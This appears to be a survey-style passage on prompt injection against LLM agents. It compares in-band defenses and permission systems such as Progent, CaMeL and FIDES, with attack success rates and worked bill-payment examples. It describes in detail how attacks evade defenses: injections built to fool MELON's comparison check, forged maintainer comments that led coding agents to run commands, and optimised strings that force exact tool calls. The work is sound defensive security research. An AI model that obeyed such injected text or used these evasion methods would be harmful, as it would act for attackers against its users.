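Adding five tokens before the instruction nearly tripled ASTRA's success on Llama-3. The tokens' position may matter as much as their number, since Hofer and colleagues also had more success with tokens on both sides of the instruction. SecAlign's original test used only one position and one number of tokens, and both happened to favor the defense. Pandya and colleagues argue that developers should report how attack success changes as the attacker gets more tokens, because an injection in a web page or email can be long.

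ASTRA also shows a benefit of white-box access that comparing gradient-guided swaps with random ones wouldn't measure. An attacker with the weights can observe any part of the model's computation, including attention, and build a loss from it. Someone who can see only the model's output or its probabilities can't measure attention.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The success rates above 90% that Narisetty and colleagues cite come from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of in-band defenses. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient attacks, reinforcement learning, search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and attacks written by people. For each defense, they chose the methods they expected to work best. The table leaves out the human results.

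| Defense | How it works | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | | Gradients | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
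| Meta-SecAlign | A later version of SecAlign for agents | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a classifier | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

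Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one of their 12 defenses, RPO, which is designed to stop jailbreaks. They describe current gradient attacks as unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text, although GCG came within two points of reinforcement learning on RPO. The study provides strong evidence that in-band defenses fail against adaptive attackers, but its evidence about how gradient attacks compare with the alternatives is weak.

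The attack on StruQ was gray-box. A language model wrote the injections, and its reward was based on the probability the victim model assigned to the target phrase. Many of the injections it learned to write looked like system instructions.

MELON's failure shows how knowing a defense helps an attacker evade it. MELON relies on an injected instruction triggering the same tool call in both of its runs. Given a description of MELON, the attacking model wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if its task was to summarise a file, as it is in the second run. The tool call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON did not detect the injection.

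People did even better than the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and participants beat every challenge. On a subset where the two could be compared, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Gradient attacks have since broken Meta-SecAlign as well, in *Claudini*'s white-box tests.

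### Gates on attention

Some defenses inside the model hold up much better than SecAlign. *Heads of Security* describes one that acts directly on attention, which ASTRA also exploits. The software around the model labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template, according to where it came from. Everything a tool returns is labeled untrusted, including the whole bill, no matter what the attacker writes in it.

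Each attention head has its own set of gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1. If $a_j$ is the head's normal attention weight for token $j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the gate for that token's label, the new weight is

$$\tilde{a}_j = \frac{\sigma_j\, a_j}{\sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i}$$

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the customer's request and an instruction planted in the bill. With a gate of 1 for trusted tokens and 0.1 for untrusted ones, the request gets 91% of the attention and the planted instruction 9%.

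Attention heads have different functions, so each learns its own gates. Most learn to attend less to untrusted text, but a minority attend more, and those seem to help the model detect injections. Using the same gates for every head works less well. On AgentDojo, uniform gates that cut the attack success rate to 1.5% reduced utility under attack to 51%, while learned gates gave an attack success rate of 1.1% and utility of 60%. Training changes only the gates. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B needs about 18,000 of them, while the SecAlign training used for comparison adjusts 38 million parameters.

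The researchers first tested the gates against RL-Hammer, a black-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to write injections. An attack counted as successful if the agent's first tool call was to the attacker's tool. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best attacker succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 85% with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. When the model reasoned less before acting, the figures were 100%, 82% and 36%.

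The 10% came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, and it may partly reflect how hard it was to train the attacker. An attacker trained directly against the gates succeeded on only about 3% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from, and it then succeeded on 3% of new cases. A white-box attacker doesn't have this problem because it can learn from changes in the loss even when every attempt fails.

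### What the white-box test found

For the white-box test, GPT-5.6-Sol spent 50 rounds improving one of the best optimisers from *Claudini* for attacking the gates. The attacker added 120 tokens to an injection and tried to force the exact tool call, including its arguments. The search kept only strings that tokenised stably. The final test used 100 AgentDojo cases in which a single tool call could achieve the attacker's goal and a standard hand-written injection had failed both with and without a defense.

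The attack needed about $6 \times 10^{16}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per case to succeed in half of these cases against the gates, compared with about $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ against either the undefended model or SecAlign. On InjecAgent, the benchmark used for RL-Hammer, the gates raised the compute needed from just under $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOPs. In both tests, the attacker needed roughly three times as much compute.

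That isn't much computation. A GPU averaging $10^{14}$ operations per second, about a tenth of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, would perform $6 \times 10^{16}$ operations in ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense has no real computational security if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

The figures also apply to only one attack. With a budget of $10^{17}$ operations, the optimiser succeeded against the gates in 2% of the InjecAgent cases before GPT-5.6-Sol's changes and in 90% after them. Anyone who had tested the gates only with the earlier optimiser would have thought them nearly unbreakable on that benchmark, and a further improvement could again reduce the number of operations an attack needs.

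A bound would have to cover attacks that nobody has tried. It might guarantee, for example, that no string of 120 tokens can raise the probability of the attacker's payment above one in a million. The gates can't provide such a guarantee. They reduce the influence of untrusted tokens but can't eliminate it, because the agent has to read the amount due from the bill. As long as the bill can affect the model's next tool call, there may be some string that produces the wrong call. *Heads of Security* acknowledges that no finite set of tests can establish security.

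A threefold increase could still matter in practice. The attacker optimised a separate string for each case and knew the rest of the model's input, which someone planting text in a stranger's bill usually wouldn't know. The test didn't include universal strings. Larger models also take more computation to attack. On Llama-3.3-70B, the researchers allowed 50 times as much computation per case and could run only 20 cases. The attack succeeded in 12 cases with no defense, 6 with SecAlign and 7 with the gates, but 20 cases are too few to tell which defense was better.

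Without the gates, the attack eventually succeeded about 82% of the time on the AgentDojo cases, against both the undefended GPT-OSS-20B and the version with SecAlign. Hofer and colleagues had succeeded about 5% of the time using standard GCG to force exact tool calls on a smaller model. These results matter for permission-based defenses too, because they show that an attacker with the weights and a good optimiser can often choose both the tool an agent calls and the arguments it passes, even where a hand-written injection fails.

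## How permission-based defenses decide what an agent may do

An attacker who can choose an agent's tool calls and their arguments still needs those calls to run. Permission-based defenses focus on whether to allow each call, using ideas much older than language models.

### Three ideas from the 1970s

Narisetty and colleagues trace these defenses to three principles of computer security. The first is the reference monitor, a component that must check every action against a policy before the action takes effect. It must also resist tampering and be small enough to verify. The second is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. The third is Biba's integrity model, in which a program drops to the trust level of the least trustworthy data it reads and may not change anything above its own level.

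Biba's rule is too strict for the bill example. The agent starts at the customer's level of trust. Once it has read the bill, which an outsider may have edited, it drops to the outsider's level and may no longer order a payment. This stops the transfer to the attacker, but also the payment the customer asked for. Any system that lets an agent pay bills has to relax the rule.

### Progent: rules about tools and arguments

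Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, apply least privilege to tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For the bill, the policy might be:

```
allow read_file  when path = "bill-december-2023.txt"
allow send_money when recipient in known_payees and amount <= 500
```

A rule's conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match a text pattern. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gate checks the rules that forbid calls to that tool, then the rules that allow them, and blocks the call if no rule covers it. The agent normally gets an error message that explains the block and repeats the user's task, so it can carry on with the rest of its work.

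Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so a policy-writing model drafts them from the request and the list of tools. Its input at this point contains nothing an attacker could have written. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy-writing model, these initial policies alone reduced the attack success rate (ASR) on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%.

But an initial policy can be too narrow. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise the inbox and post the summary on Slack. Progent therefore checks after each tool call whether the policy needs to change.

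1. The policy-writing model looks at the request and the call, but not the call's result, and judges whether the policy may need to change.
2. If so, it reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. A solver compares the new policy with the old one.
4. The software applies the new policy immediately if it is a narrowing, and asks for approval if it is an expansion.

The solver is Z3, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls the old policy allows and $A(P')$ is the set the new one allows, the update is a narrowing when

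$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

and an expansion otherwise. Suppose the old policy allows payments of up to 1,000 euros to anyone. A new policy that allows up to 500 euros to one supplier is a narrowing, because the solver can't find a payment that only the new policy allows. A limit of 2,000 euros to that one supplier is an expansion, because a payment of 1,500 euros was forbidden before. It counts as an expansion even though the new policy rules out every other recipient.

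The set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. This holds even if an attacker's text completely controls the model that writes the policy.

### Who approves an expansion

The approver can be a person or a fixed setting. Shi and colleagues tested four arrangements on AgentDojo. With the initial policies and no updates, the attack success rate was 2.5%. The rate was 1.0% when the system automatically approved every expansion, and slightly lower when it denied every expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

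Progent's headline results are the 1.0% and a reduction from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another agent benchmark. Shi and colleagues chose automatic approval to represent a careless user. With automatic approval, the solver's verdict never blocks an update, so monotonic confinement can't explain the low ASR. The result shows that the policy-writing model seldom drafted rules that let the benchmark's attacks through.

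Human approval would not be very much work, since only 6% of updates were expansions. But the 0% result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and rejects malicious addresses. A customer may not know whether an unfamiliar account number belongs to the supplier.

In the bill example, much depends on the initial policy, because the request names a file but no payee. If the policy-writing model leaves out the payment tool until it knows the payee, adding the tool later is an expansion, and someone sees the account number. If the model allows payments to anyone from the start, restricting them to either the supplier's account or the attacker's is a narrowing, which the solver would accept.

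An organisation can limit this risk with fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on payments above a certain amount. Progent checks these rules first, and the policy-writing model can't override them. Shi and colleagues didn't add any such bans in their main tests. They also say that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the permissions the task requires.

### CaMeL: a program written before the agent reads anything

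CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 pattern, in which one model plans and another reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL as a privileged model, a quarantined model and an interpreter.

The privileged model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the bill, the program might be:

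```
bill = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount due", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The interpreter then runs the program line by line.

1. It calls the file-reading tool and stores the text of the bill in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
2. It passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return an account number and an amount.
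3. Before making the payment, it runs a policy check on the call and its arguments.

An instruction in the bill to make a second transfer has no effect on the program, which contains only one payment. An attacker can affect the plan itself only by influencing which of its existing branches the interpreter takes. For example, if the program made the payment only when the bill was overdue, a false date could trigger it.

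But the attacker can still change the data. A planted instruction could cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and the program's single payment would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's third step is meant to catch this. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, and combines the tags when it computes one value from others. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that neither model can change a tag, since the interpreter sets them.

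The policies are ordinary Python functions that check a call and the tags on its arguments, then allow or deny the call. *CaMeLoT* gives an example of a strict payment rule that forbids taking the recipient or the amount from an untrusted source. This rule would block the attacker's transfer, but also the genuine payment, because its recipient and amount both come from the bill.

A tag only helps if the policy checks it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a CaMeL-style example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its untrusted tag, but the policy checks only the subject and body of the outgoing message, so the call is allowed. The paper also proves that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that the system labels as trusted. This is a much stronger guarantee than any in-band defense offers, but it doesn't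 determine which values a policy should require to be trusted.

### What CaMeL costs and where it stops

Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original publication, which reports that CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

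CaMeL can reduce task success more in other settings. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a benchmark in which several agents share industrial maintenance and monitoring tasks. CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The tests used no security policies, so the whole loss came from having to plan in advance. The privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output, which is easier for stronger models.

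Better models won't solve every problem of this kind. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that CaMeL can't plan a task whose steps appear only in untrusted data, such as a request to do whatever Alice's email says. The privileged model would have to read the email to write the program, which would let the email's author control the plan.

Checking policies at the moment of the call can also waste work. Under the strict payment rule, the interpreter would read the bill and run the quarantined model before discovering that the payment is forbidden. *CaMeLoT* adds a check before anything runs. It converts the program into a diagram of its possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. For the bill, it would find that the recipient comes from the quarantined model and reject the program. The privileged model then gets a description of the problem and can try to fix the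 program.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another limit when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads files, another makes payments and a third coordinates them. If the coordinator copies text from the bill into its instruction to the payments agent, that agent's privileged model receives the text as part of a trusted request. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. All the remaining successful attacks used this route, and sending the instruction and the data through separate channels stopped them.

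A blocked call can still leak information if an attacker sees its arguments. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which the arguments can reveal information about private data that influenced the quarantined model's answer. Showing only the name of the refused tool is safe in that example.

### FIDES: labels on everything the model reads

FIDES is Microsoft's version of the same approach, but its planner doesn't have to write the whole program in advance. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's input.

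When the software combines data, it also combines the labels. The result is untrusted if any part of it is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The simplest way to use these labels is to track everything in the model's input. Once an ordinary agent reads the bill, its whole input becomes untrusted, and so does every call it makes afterwards. This approach is close to Biba's rule and blocks the genuine payment. FIDES avoids the problem by hiding untrusted data from the model.

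1. The file-reading tool returns the bill with an untrusted label. The software stores the text and shows the planning model only a variable name.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model for the account number and the amount. The software stores both answers in new variables, again with untrusted labels.
3. The planning model calls the payment tool with the variable names as arguments. The software fills in the values, checks the labels against the policy and runs or blocks the call.

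The planning model can also read a variable, but its input then takes on that variable's label. When the planning model needs only a little information, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, the quarantined model can be limited to a yes-or-no answer. A policy can allow actions based on that answer because a single bit can't carry an instruction, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

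### What FIDES checks before a payment

Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows an important call only if both the call and its arguments are trusted. In their AgentDojo tests, they used a looser rule for payments that checks the call's label but not those of its arguments. In the bill example, the choice to make a payment depends only on the customer's request, so the call is trusted and the bill gets paid. The payment would also go through if an attacker had changed the account number in the bill, whereas the stricter policy would block both the genuine payment and the altered one.

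With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's injections succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its policy checks on. Costa and colleagues corrected the count by hand because the benchmark sometimes counted a blocked call or a permitted action as a successful attack. Without policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planning model could reveal a variable containing an injection and then follow the injected instructions.

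The test also gave FIDES nearly ideal labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company has no list of future attacks, so it must decide which fields outsiders can write to. Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the deployed form of FIDES, unlabelled data counts as trusted.

The next table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack.

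| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels checked, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

FIDES lowered utility by an average of about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 points with o1 across the four settings. Costa and colleagues also report that FIDES without its policy checks lowered utility by only 6.3% with o1. Utility fell most in the banking setting because many of its tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these tasks by design, for the same reason that CaMeL can't plan them.

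### RTBAS, FORGE and ROPE

RTBAS also tracks labels, but it tries to avoid treating every call as untrusted once the agent has read a file. Costa and colleagues explain that it estimates which parts of the input influenced a call, using either the model's attention or a second model as a judge. A call that didn't depend on the bill can then keep a trusted label. Narisetty and colleagues put the reported utility loss at about 2%, far lower than for FIDES. But the estimate comes from a model rather than a fixed rule, and Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object in *ROPE* that relying on model judgments exposes the agent to injected content again.

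FORGE keeps a record of events instead of hiding data from the agent. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with links from each event to the earlier ones it may depend on. The policy is written in Datalog, a language for logical rules about facts. A rule for the bill might be:

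```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a), not KnownPayee(a).
```

This rule blocks any payment that depends on untrusted input, unless the recipient is a known payee. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its input, so any payment the agent attempts after reading the bill counts as depending on untrusted input. The payment is then allowed only if the recipient is on the bank's list of payees. Other rules can require an earlier event, such as a manager's approval.

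Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo with an agent that was reminded of the user's request after each tool call. Adding FORGE to this agent reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced utility without an attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. Under a stricter information-flow policy, utility was only 33.2%. On a customer-service benchmark, where obeying company rules is part of the task, FORGE raised the success rate on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. A language model can translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues say that people must validate the translation before using it.

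ROPE asks where each sensitive argument came from. Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request, some trusted account facts and a list of sensitive arguments. It chooses a rule for each argument. The accepted sources are:

- the user's request and verified identity;
- a source the user named, if the platform can authenticate it, such as an email from a particular person;
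- the user's own protected records, such as past transactions.

The router never reads the results of tool calls. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary code checks whether the account number appears in full in one of the accepted sources. In the bill example, a supplier the customer has paid before would pass because its account is in the transaction records. The attacker's account would fail, and so would a new supplier's account if it appeared only in the bill.

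Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds along the way. Without an attack, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7% of tasks with no defense, 36.7% with ROPE and only 6.7% with Progent. The attack success rate was 49.6% with no defense and 0.3% with ROPE. Ma and colleagues describe Progent's rules as based solely on the initial request, but the latest version of Progent can also update them, so the comparison may not reflect that version's performance.

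### Sandboxes and approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents need a different kind of permission control because one of their main tools is often the command line. Unlike a payment rule, which can check an account number, a rule about shell commands has to interpret code that could do almost anything, so it is often easier to restrict what the command can affect.

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and other resources a program can access. A network allowlist limits the addresses it can contact. Suppose a coding agent reads a project's documentation, and a planted instruction tells it to upload the user's private keys. A sandbox that confines the agent to the project folder stops it from reading keys stored elsewhere. If the keys are in the project folder, an allowlist can still stop the agent from sending them to a server that isn't on the list.

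These controls are usually coarse. Palumbo and colleagues say that sandboxing tends to block legitimate work too, for example by forbidding all external email. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected agent can send private data in a message that looks ordinary. An allowlist has the same weakness if the attacker can receive data through a permitted website. A sandbox generally doesn't track whether the data in a permitted request came from the user or from an attacker's file, which CaMeL's tags do record.

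With approval prompts, the software asks the user before taking a sensitive action, such as deleting files or connecting to a new address. The user can allow actions that no fixed rule anticipated, but has to understand each request and keep paying attention. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve requests without reading them, and that attackers can also deceive the user.

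Researchers have added finer rules to existing coding agents. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to make the Copilot Chat agent in VS Code pass security checks before it could push code to a shared repository. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, by routing its tool calls through a separate program. The attack success rate fell to around 1% on a version of AgentDojo's tasks. This approach needs no changes to the agent's code, but it can't check tools built into the agent, because their calls never pass through the separate program. Such a program can be a reference monitor only if the agent has no other way to act.

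### The parts of each system

The table separates the parts that run as fixed code from the models that read untrusted text. The utility figures are percentages of tasks completed and come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Fixed code | Models that read untrusted text | What the gate checks | Reported utility cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Rule check and solver | The agent, and the policy-writing model during updates | Tool name and arguments | Little or none on AgentDojo |
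| CaMeL | Interpreter and policy functions | The quarantined model | The call, and the sources and permitted readers of its arguments | From 84% to 77% on AgentDojo under attack, with o3 |
| FIDES | Label tracking and policy check | The quarantined model, and the planning model if it reveals a variable | Labels of the call and, under stricter policies, its arguments | About 34 points on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 23 with o1 |
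| RTBAS | Check on labels | The agent, and the model that estimates what influenced a call | Labels of the data behind the call | About 2% |
| FORGE | Event graph and Datalog rules | The agent | The call and the events it may depend on | From 83.7% to 62.5% on AgentDojo |
| ROPE | Origin labels and value check | The agent | Whether sensitive values appear in accepted sources | From 46.7% to 36.7% on AgentDyn, with GPT-4o-mini |

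## What an optimised string can and cannot change under a permission system

A hijacked agent behind a gate does harm only if it proposes a harmful action and the gate permits that action. An attacker's text affects what the agent proposes, and an optimiser with enough computation can often make the agent almost certain to propose the action the attacker chose. The text can affect the gate's decision only by changing the gate's inputs or its rules.

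### The ceiling set by a fixed policy

Suppose that the policy is final before the agent reads any untrusted text, and that the gate compares only the proposed call with it. For a harmful action $a$ and an adversarial string $s$,

$$P(a \text{ runs} \mid s) = P(\text{agent proposes } a \mid s) \times G(a)$$

where $G(a)$ is 1 if the policy permits the action and 0 if it doesn't. The string appears only in the first factor. GCG might raise that factor from one in a million to nearly 1, but if $G(a)$ is 0, the action still never runs. The gate gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so an attacker who knows the policy can only choose a target that the policy permits.

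Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 cases. In 12 of them, the policy permits an action that would achieve the attacker's goal, and in the other 88 it permits none. The table is based on the assumption that each injection works equally well in both groups.

| Injection | ASR without a gate | ASR with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30% | 3.6% |
| Optimised | 95% | 11.4% |
| Perfect | 100% | 12% |

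Optimising the string triples the attack's success rate under the permission system, even though the policy permits the same actions as before. No string can raise that rate above 12%.

Repeating an attack raises the chance that it will manipulate the model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Repetition doesn't help against a fixed gate, which will block the same payment every time.

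However, the 12% ceiling applies when a benchmark assigns the attacker's goals in advance, and a real attacker can choose a goal to suit the task. Suppose the 100 cases pair ten user tasks with ten attacker goals. If all 12 permitted cases belong to two of the tasks, the other eight tasks are safe from all ten goals. But if every task has at least one permitted goal, an attacker who can choose the goal could succeed in all ten tasks.

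### What the ceiling assumes

The calculation assumes that the policy permits only what its author intended, that every action goes through the permission check, that data is labelled correctly and that the code has no bugs. If any of these assumptions is false, the true maximum can be higher than the calculated one.

Policies can easily permit too much, for example by allowing payments to anyone when the user hasn't given an account number. Shi and colleagues would narrow such a policy to a single account once a lookup tool has returned the payee's number. This is safe only if an attacker can't change what the lookup tool returns.

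Permission systems generally trust the user's own message, so if someone tricks a user into pasting in untrusted text, that text gets a trusted label. Labels can also get lost between agents, as in the attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues found on groups of CaMeL agents, where one agent copied untrusted text into its instruction to another.

Bugs are the easiest of these problems to rule out by proof. The interpreter in *The LLMbda Calculus* has a machine-checked theorem that secrets can't affect public outputs, except by changing whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for every untrusted input, so it covers optimised strings as well as hand-written ones. It doesn't guarantee that the policy is right, though, and attacks still succeeded against an agent built on this interpreter in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

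For some gates, $G$ depends on the agent's history as well as the current call, as in FORGE when a rule requires a manager's approval. A string that changes an earlier permitted call may then change the gate's later decision.

An optimised string can't introduce a flaw in a permission system, such as a missing check or a wrong label. But if a flaw already exists, exploiting it may require a particular output from the model, and an optimised string may produce that output more reliably than a hand-written injection would.

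Even if none of these things go wrong, attacker-written text can still affect several parts of a permission system.

| Exposed part | What the text can change | What gradients could add |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Which permitted call the agent makes, and with what arguments | An exact call |
| Quarantined model | The values it returns | An exact value |
| Policy-writing or screening model | The rules or verdicts it produces | A string that works on both this model and the agent |
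| User approval | What the user sees before deciding | A misleading explanation from the agent |
| Side channels | Visible events that depend on private data | More reliable control over those events |
| Answers to the user | What the agent tells the user | A chosen false answer |

### Harm through permitted actions

If the policy lets the agent pay anyone up to 500 euros, it permits a payment of 499 euros to the attacker. The attacker needs the agent to produce the right account number and an amount under the limit. The optimised attacks in *Heads of Security* could often force an exact call like this.

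Writing the plan in advance doesn't prevent this kind of harm either. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. An agent has control-flow integrity if it takes only actions in a plan made from trusted input. It has data-flow integrity if the results, including the arguments of each action, also stay within what the user authorised. CaMeL's fixed program provides control-flow integrity, but data-flow integrity depends on CaMeL's policies.

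The difference is especially important for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner can't predict what a web page will look like, so it writes many branches, such as one for closing a cookie notice if the page shows one. In an attack called branch steering, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent will click on it without departing from its plan. Zingrillo and colleagues tested branch steering in 74 attack configurations on CaMeL-NOVA, a version of CaMeL for such agents that runs without data-flow policies. The attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 90.5% against an ordinary agent with no fixed plan.

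Zingrillo and colleagues then built COBRA, which attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any page. The limits can cover the sites the agent may contact, the operations it may perform there and the values it may send. Fixed code checks the web request that a click produces, because the click alone doesn't show what it will do. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in the full benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's utility. When they switched off the protection that each group of attacks was designed to test, 174 of the 199 succeeded. Most of the attacks could therefore steer the agent, and COBRA stopped them by blocking the resulting requests.

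If the limits are right and the checks are complete, optimising the attacks further could not have raised their success rate above 0%. But COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, and it doesn't count how often the agent performs a permitted operation. An attacker could still steer the agent into the wrong permitted branch, or perhaps get it to make the same permitted payment twice.

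### False data instead of false instructions

Most prompt injections tell the agent to do something the user didn't ask for. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the agent keeps working on the user's task but relies on forged information. The attacker's text imitates data that the agent has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email or the record of an earlier tool call. In the bill example, the planted text could imitate an entry from the customer's payment history to make the attacker's account look like one the supplier has used before.

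The forgery works because tools return trusted and untrusted data together in one block of text. For example, an email's sender address comes from the email service, while its body comes from whoever wrote it. Ordinary software separates the two by exact rules, but a language model infers where one field ends and the next begins, so even an imperfect imitation can mislead it. Choi and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the forgeries succeeded 31% to 43% of the time in JSON data and 33% to 100% of the time in descriptions of web pages.

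The attack also worked on commercial agents. On a shopping site, a forged page element in a product review made browser agents click the buy button when the user had only asked for a summary of the reviews. Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command because a forged comment appeared to come from the project's maintainer. The same agents accepted malicious code into a project without reading it, because the attacker's description of the code included a fake record of the agent having already looked at it.

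Choi and colleagues then added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. The agent used GPT-5.2. Instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any setup, and 0.2% with no added defense. The table shows how often the data injections succeeded.

| Defense | ASR, data injection |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that screens inputs | 50.0% |
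| AlignmentCheck, a model that screens the agent's actions | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans before it acts | 40.7% |
| Random identifiers added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Progent stopped the attacks when its policy restricted the argument that the attacker had falsified. CaMeL without policies kept the injected text away from the planning model, but the quarantined model still extracted false values from it. CaMeL's normal policies should have caught more of these values. Choi and colleagues found that the software dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, and reported this as a bug. A wrong label like this can let an attacker do more, even when the policy is sound.

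The simple defense of adding random identifiers to field names helped because an attacker can't predict them. Having the model's weights wouldn't change that, since ordinary software picks new ones for each run. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in a history that the agent had to add up.

### Gradients against a quarantined model

Choi and colleagues designed their forgeries by hand. A white-box attacker could go further by using the token-forcing loss on the quarantined model, with their own account number as the target. This looks like one of the easier ways to use gradients against a permission system, because the attacker has to control only one model and the target is short and can be copied from the planted text.

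The attacker may well have the weights. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that splitting the agent in two lets a company's closed model do the planning while an open model handles the user's private data locally. This is good for privacy, but anyone can then download the weights of the model that reads untrusted content.

The same paper reports a gradient attack of this kind on CaMeL-NOVA, in which the researchers altered the pixels of an advertising banner. The quarantined model, which reads the screen for the planner, then returned false coordinates for the item it was asked to find, along with plausible reasoning. A second model checked each answer against the screenshot and the instruction, but the attack got past this check even when the researchers made the check strict enough to raise many false alarms.

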